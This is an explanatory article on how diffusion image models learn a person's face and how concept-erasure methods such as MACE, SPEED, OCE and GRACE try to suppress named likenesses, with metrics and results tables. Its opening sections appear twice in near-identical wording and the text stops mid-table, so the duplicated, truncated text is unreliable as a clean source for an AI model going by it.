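# Can a generative model be made to refuse to resemble a specific person?

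## How a model learns a person's face or voice, and where it can be stopped

A generative model is a program that produces new images, video or speech after training on many existing ones. Some of these models can produce a likeness, meaning a face or voice that people or a recognition system would take for a particular person's. Both public figures and private people have asked developers to prevent this, in part because strangers have used the models to make degrading or deceptive pictures of them. Developers have tried four methods: erasing a named person from a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces), making a model unlearn a face or voice that has no name, filtering requests and outputs, and limiting some systems to people who consent. Which of these can work depends on how the likeness gets into the output.

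### From a name to a face

Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. They are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt such as "a photo of Jodie Foster". Their design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

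A text encoder splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder takes the earlier words into account, so "Foster" after "Jodie" gets a different list from "Foster" after "Norman". These numbers work more like coordinates than a picture, and the next network has to supply everything visual.

That network starts from random noise. To save computing power it works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and a separate decoder expands the finished latent into pixels at the end. As *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) sets out the procedure, the network estimates at each step how much of the latent is noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a clean latent remains. The prompt enters through cross-attention, the layers in which the words influence parts of the image. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

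Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each patch of the latent supplies a query (Q). Each word supplies a key (K) and a value (V), which the layer computes by multiplying the word's embedding by two learned matrices. The layer compares the patch's query with every word's key and converts the scores into shares that add up to one (d is only a scaling constant). It then gives the patch a blend of the words' values in those shares. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows these shares as maps for a picture of a bear and a bird, with one map for each of the two words. In the Foster prompt, the patches where a head is forming would probably draw heavily on the two words of the name.

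The system also amplifies the prompt's effect on the picture, including the effect of any name in it. At each step it makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write this as blank + α(prompt − blank), with α greater than one.

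A model learns to associate Jodie Foster's name with her face during training. The training procedure takes a captioned photograph, adds a known amount of noise ε, and has the network estimate that noise from the noisy latent z, the step number t and the encoded caption c. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖², and moves on to the next photograph. Over many pictures whose captions contain "Jodie Foster", the error falls if the network associates the name's embedding with what those pictures have in common, which is mostly her face. The association is spread across many weights, all of which also serve other purposes.

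*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) collected the names of 1,269 people with English Wikipedia entries, from the very famous to the obscure, and paired each with an altered name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Image models often reproduced the real person when given a celebrity's name, but for unfamiliar names they invented a plausible face based on the sex and ethnicity the name suggested. Results varied considerably between models. Given the name of the actress Casey Wilson, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) produced faces that scored above 0.37 for similarity to her photograph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while two versions of Flux, a newer family, stayed below 0.07. Users have speculated that Flux's developer removed names from the training captions, though Alper and colleagues could cite only informal discussion of this.

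### How many photographs it takes

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) made the first serious estimate of how many training images a model needs to imitate a person or an art style, in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*. Retraining a model each time one more photograph of a person was added would have been too expensive, so they compared people who already appeared in the training data different numbers of times. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they counted the images that really showed each person (on average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned someone did), generated 1,000 pictures of each, and measured how closely the faces matched. They then ordered people by image count and used a statistical algorithm to find where the similarity scores jumped. For the first version of Stable Diffusion, the jump came at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians.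 Across people and art styles, they put the range at 200 to 600.

The final version of the work, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, moved the figures up somewhat, to 399 and 284 for the same model, and added an older model that needed 626 images per celebrity. The range became 200 to 700. As a check, they fine-tuned a model on people it had never seen, and imitation set in at about 250 images. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.)

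These are averages, and individuals vary. The model imitated Thandiwe Newton well even though she appeared to have only 172 images, but another 12,177 carried the older spelling "Thandie". Cacee Cobb had 706 images but a poor likeness, probably because she was alone in only six of them and the model had little evidence of which face belonged to the name.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes a later test on an open-weight image model, using 170 everyday photographs of a volunteer whom the model could not have seen before. The developers mixed the photographs into a training set of 12.6 million images, repeating them to make 5,814 examples with English captions and as many with Chinese ones. They found that reliable memorisation took about 4,500 exposures per language. That number counts repeats, whereas Verma and colleagues counted images in the dataset, so it doesn't mean that newer models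 need ten times as much material. If anything, the 170 distinct photographs are more worrying, since they fall below the 200-to-700 range. I would not treat any count as safe.

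## How a model learns a person's face or voice, and where it can be stopped

A generative model is a program that produces new images, video or speech after training on a large stock of existing ones. Some of these models can produce a likeness, meaning a face or voice that people or a recognition system would take for a particular person's. Public figures and private people have asked developers to prevent this, in part because strangers have used the models to make degrading or deceptive pictures of them. Developers have tried to comply in four ways: erasing a named person from a model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model produces), making models unlearn a face or voice that has no name attached, filtering users' requests and the model's outputs, and limiting some systems to people who consent. Which of these can work depends on how the likeness gets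 into the output.

### From a name to a face

Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models that anyone can download, run and alter. These are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt such as "a photo of Jodie Foster". Their design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

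A text encoder splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder takes earlier words into account, so "Foster" gets a different list after "Jodie" than after "Norman". The numbers work more like coordinates than a picture, so the next network has to supply everything visual.

That network starts from random noise. To save computing power it works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and a separate decoder expands the finished latent into pixels at the end. As *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) sets out the procedure, the network estimates at each step how much of the latent is noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a clean latent remains. The prompt enters through cross-attention, the layers in which the words influence parts of the image. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

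Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each patch of the latent supplies a query (Q). Each word supplies a key (K) and a value (V), which the layer computes by multiplying the word's embedding by two learned matrices. The layer scores the patch's query against every word's key, converts the scores into shares that add up to one (d is only a scaling constant), and gives the patch an average of the words' values, weighted by those shares. Researchers can draw each word's shares as a map over the image. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) does this for the words "bear" and "bird" in a picture of both animals. In the Foster prompt, the patches where a head is forming would probably draw heavily on the two words of the name.

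The system also amplifies the prompt's effect on the picture, including the effect of a person's name. At each step, it makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives the rule, which amounts to blank + α(prompt − blank), with α greater than one.

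The name contributes Foster's face because of how the model was trained. The trainer takes a captioned photograph, adds a known amount of noise ε, and has the network estimate that noise from the noisy latent z, the step number t and the encoded caption c. The training procedure adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖², and moves on to the next photograph. Over many pictures whose captions contain "Jodie Foster", the error falls if the name's embedding calls up what those pictures have in common, which is mostly her face. The association between name and face ends up spread across many weights that also serve other purposes.

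In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 1,269 people with English Wikipedia entries, from the very famous to the obscure, and paired each with an altered version, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Given a celebrity's name, the models often reproduced the real person. Given an unfamiliar name, they invented a plausible face based on the demographics the name suggested. Results differed considerably between models. For Casey Wilson, a celebrity in the dataset, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) produced faces that scored above 0.37 for similarity to the real photograph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while two versions of Flux, another model family, stayed below 0.07. Users have speculated that Flux's developer removed names from the training captions, but Alper and colleagues could cite only informal discussion of this.

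### How many photographs it takes

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) gave an early estimate of how many pictures a model needs to learn a person's face in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*. Retraining a model repeatedly with different numbers of photographs of the same person would have been too expensive, so they compared people whose differing fame gave them different numbers of training images. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they estimated how many training images showed each person (on average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned someone actually showed them), generated 1,000 pictures of each, and measured how closely the faces matched. They then ordered people by image count and used a statistical algorithm to find where the similarity scores jumped. For the first version of Stable Diffusion, the jump was at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for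 politicians. They summarised their results as a range of 200 to 600 images.

The final version of the work, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), *How Many Images Does It Take?*, moved the figures up somewhat, to 399 and 284 for the same model, and added another model that needed 626 images per celebrity. The range became 200 to 700. As a check, they fine-tuned a model on concepts it had never seen, and imitation set in at about 250 images. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.)

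These estimates are for a whole group, and individuals differ from them. The model imitated Thandiwe Newton well from what appeared to be only 172 images, but another 12,177 used the spelling "Thandie". Cacee Cobb had 706 images, yet the model produced a poor likeness, perhaps because she was alone in only six of them and the model had little evidence of which face matched her name.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open-weight image model, puts the point of reliable memorisation at about 4,500 exposures per language. The developers took 170 everyday photographs of a volunteer whose face had never appeared in the model's earlier training and mixed them into a set of 12.6 million images. They repeated the photographs until the set held 5,814 examples with English captions and as many with Chinese ones. The 4,500 figure counts repeats, whereas Verma and colleagues counted images in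 the dataset, so it doesn't mean that newer models need ten times as much material. If anything, the 170 distinct photographs are more worrying, because they fall below the 200-to-700 range. A developer who kept everyone under 200 images would have no guarantee that the model wouldn't memorise someone's face.

### Three routes to a likeness

Most private people probably have far fewer than 170 captioned photographs in a training set, and some of the celebrities on Verma's list had none. For the least famous tenth of their names, Alper and colleagues' test barely distinguished the pictures for real names from those for altered ones, scoring between 0.41 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. Even these people have Wikipedia entries, so typing the name of a schoolteacher or a neighbour will almost always produce a picture of someone else.

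A user can get around this with a photograph, because many systems accept a picture of a face along with the prompt. *FaceID-6M* (2025), which presents a dataset for building these systems, describes how they are trained. A detector extracts the face from a captioned photograph, and the diffusion model learns to reconstruct the whole photograph from the face and the caption. After enough training, the model can do the same with a face that wasn't in the training set, because it has learned to copy faces in general. *Gen-AFFECT* (2025) lists several ways to feed in the face. PhotoMaker merges the face's embedding with those of the words, while IP-Adapter adds separate cross-attention layers for the face alongside those for text. Either way, the user supplies the identity when generating the image. This is the method at issue in Meta's Muse Image. Voice cloning works on the same principle,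 with a short recording instead of a photograph.

The remaining route is to change the model. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, ties a person to a prompt word using a handful of pictures. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a paper on defences against this kind of copying, used four per person in its experiments, far fewer than the 250 in Verma's check. But DreamBooth devotes all the extra training to one subject, and Verma and colleagues distinguished such targeted tuning from the ordinary training they wanted to measure.

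Fine-tuning also now takes little computing power, largely because of LoRA, a small add-on to a model's weights that people train instead of the whole model. LoRA keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it to give W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000-by-4 B and a 4-by-1,000 A together hold 8,000. The resulting file is small enough to share easily, and anyone with the base model can load it.

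A private person faces little risk from someone prompting a model with their name, but considerable risk from someone using their photograph or an add-on to the model. Most research has focused on erasing names, which mainly helps famous people.

### Where a developer can step in

The earliest place to stop a model from learning a person's face is the training data. A developer can remove the person's pictures before training starts, but has to find them first, and the Newton case shows how a search by name can go wrong. A search by face raises the problem of deciding which pictures to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ask whether a deletion request should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person appears in the background.

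After training, a developer can edit the weights. This is the usual form of concept erasure, which means changing a model, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Kim and Qi describe a common recipe: continue training until the new model's noise estimate for the unwanted prompt matches the old model's estimate for a harmless substitute. In the running example that means minimising

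‖new(z, "Jodie Foster") − old(z, "a woman")‖²

A faster variant skips the training and solves directly for new key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, so that the name's embedding produces what the substitute's embedding used to produce. MACE, which erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, builds on this idea. Other methods retrain the text encoder, and the retrained encoder also works in any other image model that uses the same one. All of these methods break the link between a name and a face. Systems such as IP-Adapter don't need that link because they feed in a photograph through separate cross-attention layers, so there is no obvious reason why these edits would stop them from reproducing the face.

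Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the image is forming. The amplifier described above can push the image away from a concept as well as towards one, and some methods adjust the prompt's embeddings before they reach the image network. The protection lasts only as long as whoever runs the model keeps the extra code switched on.

The last two places are outside the model. A guard can block a request if it detects a name in the prompt or a known face in an uploaded photograph, or it can check the finished image or recording and withhold it. Guards are the only measures here that deal with an uploaded photograph without changing the model. They suit companies that run a model on their own servers, but users of an open-weight model can delete them.

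### Removing and suppressing

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, which the word "unlearning" tends to blur. Removal means taking data out of the training set so that it has no influence on the weights. The only sure way to do this is to retrain the model, in whole or in part, without the data, which is often too expensive at the scale of current models. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, whatever the weights contain. In their scheme, concept erasure counts as suppression even though it changes the weights, because it starts with a model already trained on the person's pictures and does not guarantee that their influence is gone.

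Suppressing a face in a model's output may leave it in the weights. That matters if the law requires deletion, or if someone finds a prompt or a bit of retraining that brings the face back. Removal doesn't ensure that the output changes. For example, CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw Mickey Mouse because visitors to Disney parks had put their own snapshots under such licences. A person's face can remain in the training data in the same way, through other people's photographs. If someone was never in the training data, there is nothing to remove, but the model can still produce their likeness from an uploaded photograph.

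To block a face with a filter, the operator has to keep some record of it. Someone who wants a company to have nothing to do with their face may therefore have to share it with that company first.

### Telling whether it worked

Each of these measures should be judged on suppression, resistance and collateral damage. Suppression is how well the measure stops the model from producing the likeness of a particular person, the target. Resistance is whether the likeness stays away when someone retrains the model or tries an adversarial prompt (an input designed to make a model produce what it was changed or told not to produce). An attack's success rate means little unless readers know whether the attack requires access to the model's weights or only a text box. Collateral damage is the loss of ability to produce other people or things, above all the retained people, whom the model should still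 be able to draw. No single score is enough, because a model that can produce only blank images would still have perfect suppression.

To measure suppression, experimenters generate a batch of images using the target's name and count how many still show the target. For famous people, they often use a celebrity classifier, which is a face recogniser trained on a fixed list of celebrities. The same classifier can check retained people if they are on the list. For people who aren't, experimenters measure face similarity by using a recogniser to turn each face into an embedding and comparing the generated face with real photographs. Speaker recognition does the same for voices. *No Way To Steal My Face* compares each generated image with all four of the person's photographs and averages the results, which limits the effect of a single unrepresentative photograph.

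Someone has to choose the similarity score at which a comparison counts as a match. Lowering this cut-off catches more true likenesses but also raises the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly count as matches. Even a low rate can produce many false matches when each upload is compared with many people. If a guard checks uploads against a block-list of 10,000 people with a false match rate of one in a million, about one innocent upload in a hundred will match somebody on the list.

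The standard measure of general damage is FID, a distance between two sets of images. It passes both sets through a network trained on ordinary objects and compares the average and spread of the resulting embeddings. A low value against the original model's images means that little has changed. Verma and colleagues rejected FID for their own purpose because such networks cannot reliably tell one person's face from another's. An erasure method could therefore replace every celebrity it was meant to preserve with a passable stranger, and FID might hardly change.

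Face recognisers are better suited to the job, but their scores don't always match human judgement. Verma and colleagues had 15 people rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the recogniser's scores. Alper and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 celebrities and got 0.56. Their correlation varied widely by group, from 0.74 for White faces and 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino faces to 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. The subgroups are small, so the exact values are uncertain. The choice of recogniser also matters. Verma and colleagues dropped FaceNet, which is widely used, because it was poor at telling people of certain demographic groups apart.

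People also recognise each other by hair, clothes, build and setting, which a face recogniser crops away. An image that the recogniser doesn't match to the target can therefore still fool the target's colleagues. An edit can also garble a face so badly that the software finds no face, and the experimenter then has to decide whether to count that as a success or as damage.

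## How MACE erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion

Early erasure methods usually targeted one or a few concepts. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing 100 celebrities while leaving its pictures of 100 others unchanged. They estimated that retraining Stable Diffusion without the unwanted pictures would take more than 150,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. Groups that later timed MACE found that it took about half an hour.

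MACE (mass concept erasure) builds on four methods from 2023 and competes with them. Its targets included Bill Clinton, and the retained people included Bill Murray. The pair is useful because an edit that weakens the link between "Bill" and Clinton's face may also weaken the link to Murray's.

### The methods MACE built on

*ESD.* This method, which comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), runs the amplifier described earlier in reverse and trains the model on the result. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model ("old") and adjusts a second copy ("new") until the new estimate for "Bill Clinton" matches

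old(z, blank) − η[old(z, "Bill Clinton") − old(z, blank)]

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full loss, which is the squared distance between the new estimate and this target. When η is 1, the name pushes the estimate as far in the opposite direction as it did before. The method needs only the name, not photographs. The ESD-x version changes the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the other layers. The method's weakness is that the target specifies only what to avoid. *All but One* (2023) points out that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated, and in the MACE experiments, ESD's pictures of erased celebrities were less likely to contain a face.

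*Concept Ablation.* *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) trains the model to replace the target with a broader "anchor" concept, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. An earlier attempt simply made the model worse at pictures of the target, but this also harmed closely related concepts. One variant of the anchor method trains the model to make the same noise estimate for both prompts, as in the earlier example of Jodie Foster and "a woman". The other continues ordinary training on generated pictures of random cats captioned "photo of Grumpy Cat". *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) gives the loss for this second variant as the usual noise-estimation error with a weight for each step. According to *All but One*, the method still affects nearby concepts.

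A name can only affect the picture if patches of the image attend to it. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) therefore trains every cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion to give the target's name as little attention as possible. MACE uses a similar loss in its second step.

*UCE.* Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did without training. They solved directly for new key and value matrices, the shortcut mentioned earlier. If c is the embedding of a name to erase, c* its substitute and p a concept to keep, the new matrix W should minimise

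Σ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a straight line through points. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

W = (Σ W_old c*cᵀ + Σ W_old ppᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. But the same matrix has to process every word in every prompt, so each additional name requires a further compromise. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by erasing artists' styles. They used CLIP, a model that gives text and images comparable embeddings, to score how well the pictures matched their prompts. The score was 31.32 for the original model, 30.08 with 100 artists erased and 21.06 with 500. FID rose from about 15 with 100 artists erased to about 72 with 500.

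### Cleaning the words around the name

Lu and colleagues found that a prompt can produce the target even if the name contributes nothing. The text encoder computes each word's embedding partly from the words before it, so the embedding of "photo" in "Bill Clinton in an official photo" contains some trace of Clinton. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

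MACE therefore begins with the other words. For each one, it takes the embedding f from a prompt about Clinton and the embedding g of the same word in a prompt where "a person" replaces his name. It then solves for a key matrix W′ that minimises

Σ‖W′f − Wg‖² + λ₁Σ‖W′p − Wp‖²

The first sum makes "photo" behave as if the prompt had never mentioned Clinton. The second discourages changes to everything else, with p standing for words from a large collection of everyday image captions. As with UCE, there is a direct solution:

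W′ = (Σ Wgfᵀ + λ₁Σ Wppᵀ)(Σ ffᵀ + λ₁Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

Lu and colleagues treated the value matrix the same way. They left the name's own words out of the first sum because redirecting "Bill" at this stage could affect everyone else named Bill.

For celebrities, MACE also adds the names of the retained people to the second sum, with a separate weight. This weight is 0.8 for erasing one celebrity, 8 for ten and 20 for 100, apparently because retained people like Murray need stronger protection when more celebrities are erased.

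### One add-on per person

The name itself comes next. For each target, Lu and colleagues generated eight pictures with the original model and used a segmentation program to outline the person in each. They added noise to the pictures, ran them through the model and trained a LoRA to reduce the attention that the outlined area pays to the name. The loss is

Σᵢ Σₗ ‖Aᵢₗ ⊙ M‖²

where Aᵢₗ is the attention map for word i of the name in layer l, and M is the outline. The symbol ⊙ means patch-by-patch multiplication, which sets everything outside the outline to zero. Each LoRA is as thin as possible, with one column multiplied by one row for every matrix it changes, and its training takes only 50 updates.

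Cleaning the surrounding words first makes sense because attention shares always add up to one, so whatever share "Bill Clinton" loses must go to other words in the prompt. If "photo" still carried traces of Clinton, the model could get his face from there.

### Training on the late steps

So far, little protects Murray from a LoRA that has learned to ignore the word "Bill". His main protection is the timing of the training. Stable Diffusion uses a noise scale of 1,000 steps, counting down from pure noise. Near the start, a portrait is a vague outline that could become almost anyone. At some later point the person's identity is fixed, and the remaining steps fill in the details. A LoRA that interferes with the early steps of Clinton's portrait therefore also interferes with Murray's.

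Lu and colleagues chose the training steps at random from a distribution that favours the range from 200 to 400:

ξ(t) = [σ(0.05(t − 200)) − σ(0.05(t − 400))] / Z

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from zero to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability rises around step 200 and falls around step 400, so training rarely covers the early part of the process. Lu and colleagues say this helps most with long lists of names that share words, and only slightly otherwise.

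### Merging 100 add-ons

At this stage there are 100 LoRAs, each trained to suppress one person. The obvious way to combine them is to add a weighted average of their changes to the model, but then Clinton's LoRA also acts on prompts about everyone else. Lu and colleagues instead used each LoRA as a source of correct answers for its own name. They fed "Bill Clinton" through the Clinton LoRA, recorded the output, did the same for the other 99 people and solved for a single matrix W* that came as close as possible to all of the recorded outputs:

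Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W*fᵢⱼ − (W′ + ΔWᵢ)fᵢⱼ‖² + λ₂Σ‖W*p − Wp‖²

Here ΔWᵢ is the change made by person i's LoRA, and fᵢⱼ is the embedding of word j in that person's prompts. The second sum again limits changes to the preserved words, and the problem can again be solved directly.

The finished model has the same size and structure as the original and contains no separate add-on that a user could delete. That is an advantage over a filter, but it doesn't make the change permanent. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* said that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". More than three years later, *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observed that researchers had paid little attention to whether erasure survives further fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do.

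### The 100-celebrity test

Lu and colleagues picked 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw and a celebrity classifier, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, could recognise. They listed 100 to erase and 100 to retain. Shared first names were common. Besides the two Bills, the erased list had Jennifer Aniston, Jennifer Lawrence and Jennifer Lopez, while the retained list had Jennifer Connelly. They generated 25 pictures of each person using five prompts, for a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and a picture at a public event.

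The classifier's recognition rate for the erased celebrities fell from 96.48% to 4.31%. For the celebrities the model was meant to retain, it fell from 93.88% to 84.56%, a loss of about a tenth of their recognisable pictures.

To compare methods, Lu and colleagues combined the two results in a harmonic mean, which is low if either result is poor. The first ingredient is the share of target pictures that the classifier failed to recognise, 1 − 0.0431 = 0.9569. The second is the recognition rate for retained people, 0.8456. This gives

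2 / (1/0.9569 + 1/0.8456) = 2 / (1.0450 + 1.1826) = 0.8978

or 89.78 on a scale of 100. The original model scores 6.79 because it erases almost nobody. An ordinary average would have given it a flattering 48.7.

Among the older methods, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation did little harm to retained celebrities, mainly because they barely erased the targets. UCE erased targets better, but its recognition rate for retained people dropped quickly once the list went beyond ten names. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because some were never meant for long lists and Lu and colleagues ran them with their recommended settings. MACE's combined score also declined between ten names and 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could be a problem for lists of thousands.

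A more serious limitation is that MACE used the names of the 100 retained celebrities in its preservation terms, so the 84.56% covers only people it was set up to preserve. A developer can't list everyone users might want to draw, and celebrities on neither list may have been preserved less well. The test also provides little evidence about indirect requests, because all five celebrity prompts used the person's name. Lu and colleagues checked synonyms mainly for objects such as aeroplanes and cats, since celebrities rarely have exact ones. A description of Clinton by his former office would have been a harder test.

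The figures are also averages, so a rate of 4.31% could mean that the model occasionally generates every target, or that a few people remain easy to generate. There is no separate score for Murray, though the sample pictures show that the model could still draw him after MACE erased Clinton.

### What each step contributed

Lu and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the method missing.

| Version | Target recognition | Retained recognition | Harmonic mean |
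|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% | 6.79 |
| Surrounding words cleaned | 67.79% | 85.05% | 46.72 |
| Cleaning and LoRAs, simple merging | 0.08% | 32.16% | 48.66 |
| Cleaning and LoRAs, least-squares merging | 18.70% | 61.78% | 70.21 |
| Full MACE, with late-step training | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78 |

With the surrounding words alone cleaned, the classifier still recognised the target in two pictures out of three. Adding the LoRAs with simple merging erased the targets, but also most of the retained celebrities. Least-squares merging nearly doubled the recognition rate for retained people, but it also made more targets recognisable.

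The late-step training then raised retained recognition by almost 23 points, which supports the idea that shared names cause much of the damage early in the process. It also cut target recognition from 18.70% to 4.31%, which Lu and colleagues attribute to more efficient training, as all 50 updates now go to the part of the process where identity takes shape. They didn't report a version with the LoRAs but without the initial cleaning, so it's hard to say how much the cleaning contributes to the full method's results.

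MACE trains both the key and value matrices, and a separate experiment tested training each alone for 50 updates. Training only the keys left recognition at 12.72% for the targets and 80.54% for the retained people. Training only the values reduced recognition of the targets to 0.77%, but also reduced recognition of the retained people to 38.65%. Values don't directly affect a layer's own attention map, though they do change what the next layer receives, and this may be why training them alone does so much damage to the retained people.

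### Later methods: from half an hour to five seconds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, went back to UCE's direct editing and tried to fix its collateral damage. UCE adds the erasure error and the preservation error together, so it can accept some harm to Murray if this helps to erase Clinton. SPEED only allows edits that should do no harm to the names it protects. It looks for a change Δ that minimises

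‖(W + ΔP)C₁ − WC*‖² + ‖ΔP‖², where PC₀ = 0

The columns of C₁, C* and C₀ are the embeddings of the targets, their substitutes and the protected names, respectively. The matrix P removes any part of the edit that would affect C₀. If embeddings had only two numbers, one for "Bill" and one for "Clinton", Bill Murray would be (1, 0) and Bill Clinton (1, 1). An edit that responds only to the second number could then change Clinton's output by any amount without changing Murray's.

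Each new protected name usually removes one direction in which the edit could move, so even real embeddings, which have several hundred numbers, run out of directions. Li and colleagues therefore calculate how far an unrestricted edit would shift each protected name and keep only the names it would shift more than average. They add slightly altered copies of these names to protect nearby embeddings too. They also hold fixed the blank prompt and the marker at the start of every prompt, because the model uses both for every picture.

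In the SPEED paper's test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPEED erased 100 celebrities in 5 seconds, while MACE took 1,736 seconds. After SPEED's edit, the classifier recognised 5.87% of the pictures of erased people and 85.54% of the pictures of retained people. MACE was slightly better on erased people, at 4.80%, but worse on retained people, at 80.20%. SPEED's better result on retained people seems more important than the time it saves. Half an hour is no great burden for a company that edits a model once before release, though the shorter time would help if people kept sending in requests or the company had many versions of a model to edit.

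Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* that adding anything to the weights is the wrong approach. A matrix can be seen as a set of arrows, and adding to it changes their lengths, their directions and the angles between them. They tested three changes to the key and value matrices on pictures of a cat. Halving all the weights made almost no difference. Turning all the arrows together changed the cat into something else, while turning each arrow separately ruined the picture. They concluded that direction encodes the concept and that the angles between arrows maintain general image quality, though this particular demonstration rests on one word and some sample pictures.

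Their method, OCE, multiplies the weights by a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which can also include a reflection) and so leaves lengths and angles alone. The basic version solves

min ‖PWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖², subject to PᵀP = I

This is the classical orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its solution is P = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M = W(C*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ. Here P is the rotation, whereas in SPEED it was a filter.

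A rotation keeps distinct points apart, so it can't move Clinton and 99 other people onto the single point for "a person". For long lists, Sun and colleagues instead rotate the whole space that the names span away from directions unrelated to the substitute, while checking the preserved words one by one. This lowered recognition of the targets from 7.59% to 3.44% and raised recognition of the people retained from 91.37% to 94.42%. The edit took 4.3 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sun and colleagues point out that SPEED's 5 seconds exclude the time needed to prepare its list of protected names.

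Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, took a different route and left the original weights frozen. They run prompts about the target through the model, record the activity inside its layers and extract the few directions in which that activity varies most. Prompts closer in meaning to the target count for more. Then they train small extra networks, or adapters, to steer the picture away from the target. The adapters aim for the prompt's meaning without the name:

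e_safe = e_prompt − (e_prompt · e_name)e_name

Both embeddings on the right come from CLIP and have length one, so the formula subtracts exactly the part of the prompt embedding that points towards the name. The method then rescales the result to length one. A second term in the loss penalises changes outside the target's directions.

During generation, each adapter has a gate that measures how much of the layer's activity lies along the target's directions and compares it with √(K/C) + 0.03, where K is the number of those directions and C is the total number. The square root is roughly the value expected by chance for unrelated activity. A prompt for Murray should leave Clinton's gate mostly closed. When several adapters act on overlapping directions, the method weakens each one so that they don't all make the same correction.

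Gong and colleagues trained their adapters on steps 400 to 800, much earlier in the process than MACE's 200 to 400, reasoning that very late steps leave little room to change the picture. Both groups see a danger in starting early, though. When Gong and colleagues varied when the adapters switched on, starting earlier erased the target more thoroughly but did more damage to similar concepts.

The GRACE tests erased up to 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 50 erased, the classifier recognised the celebrity in 3.29% of pictures of erased people and 83.02% of pictures of retained people. GRACE doesn't need a list of people to protect, so its figure for retained people may be a better guide to how erasure affects everyone else. It is much slower than direct editing, taking about 11 minutes of preparation and training per name. It also leaves the original weights intact, so anyone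 who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the adapters and generate pictures of Clinton again.

### Comparing the scores

Each group retested some of its rivals, which makes it possible to see how far the results depend on who ran the experiment.

| Test | Names erased | Retained recognition before editing | Method | Target recognition | Retained recognition | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
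| Lu and colleagues | 100 | 93.88% | MACE | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 89.66% | MACE | 4.80% | 80.20% | 87.06 |
| | | | SPEED | 5.87% | 85.54% | 89.63 |
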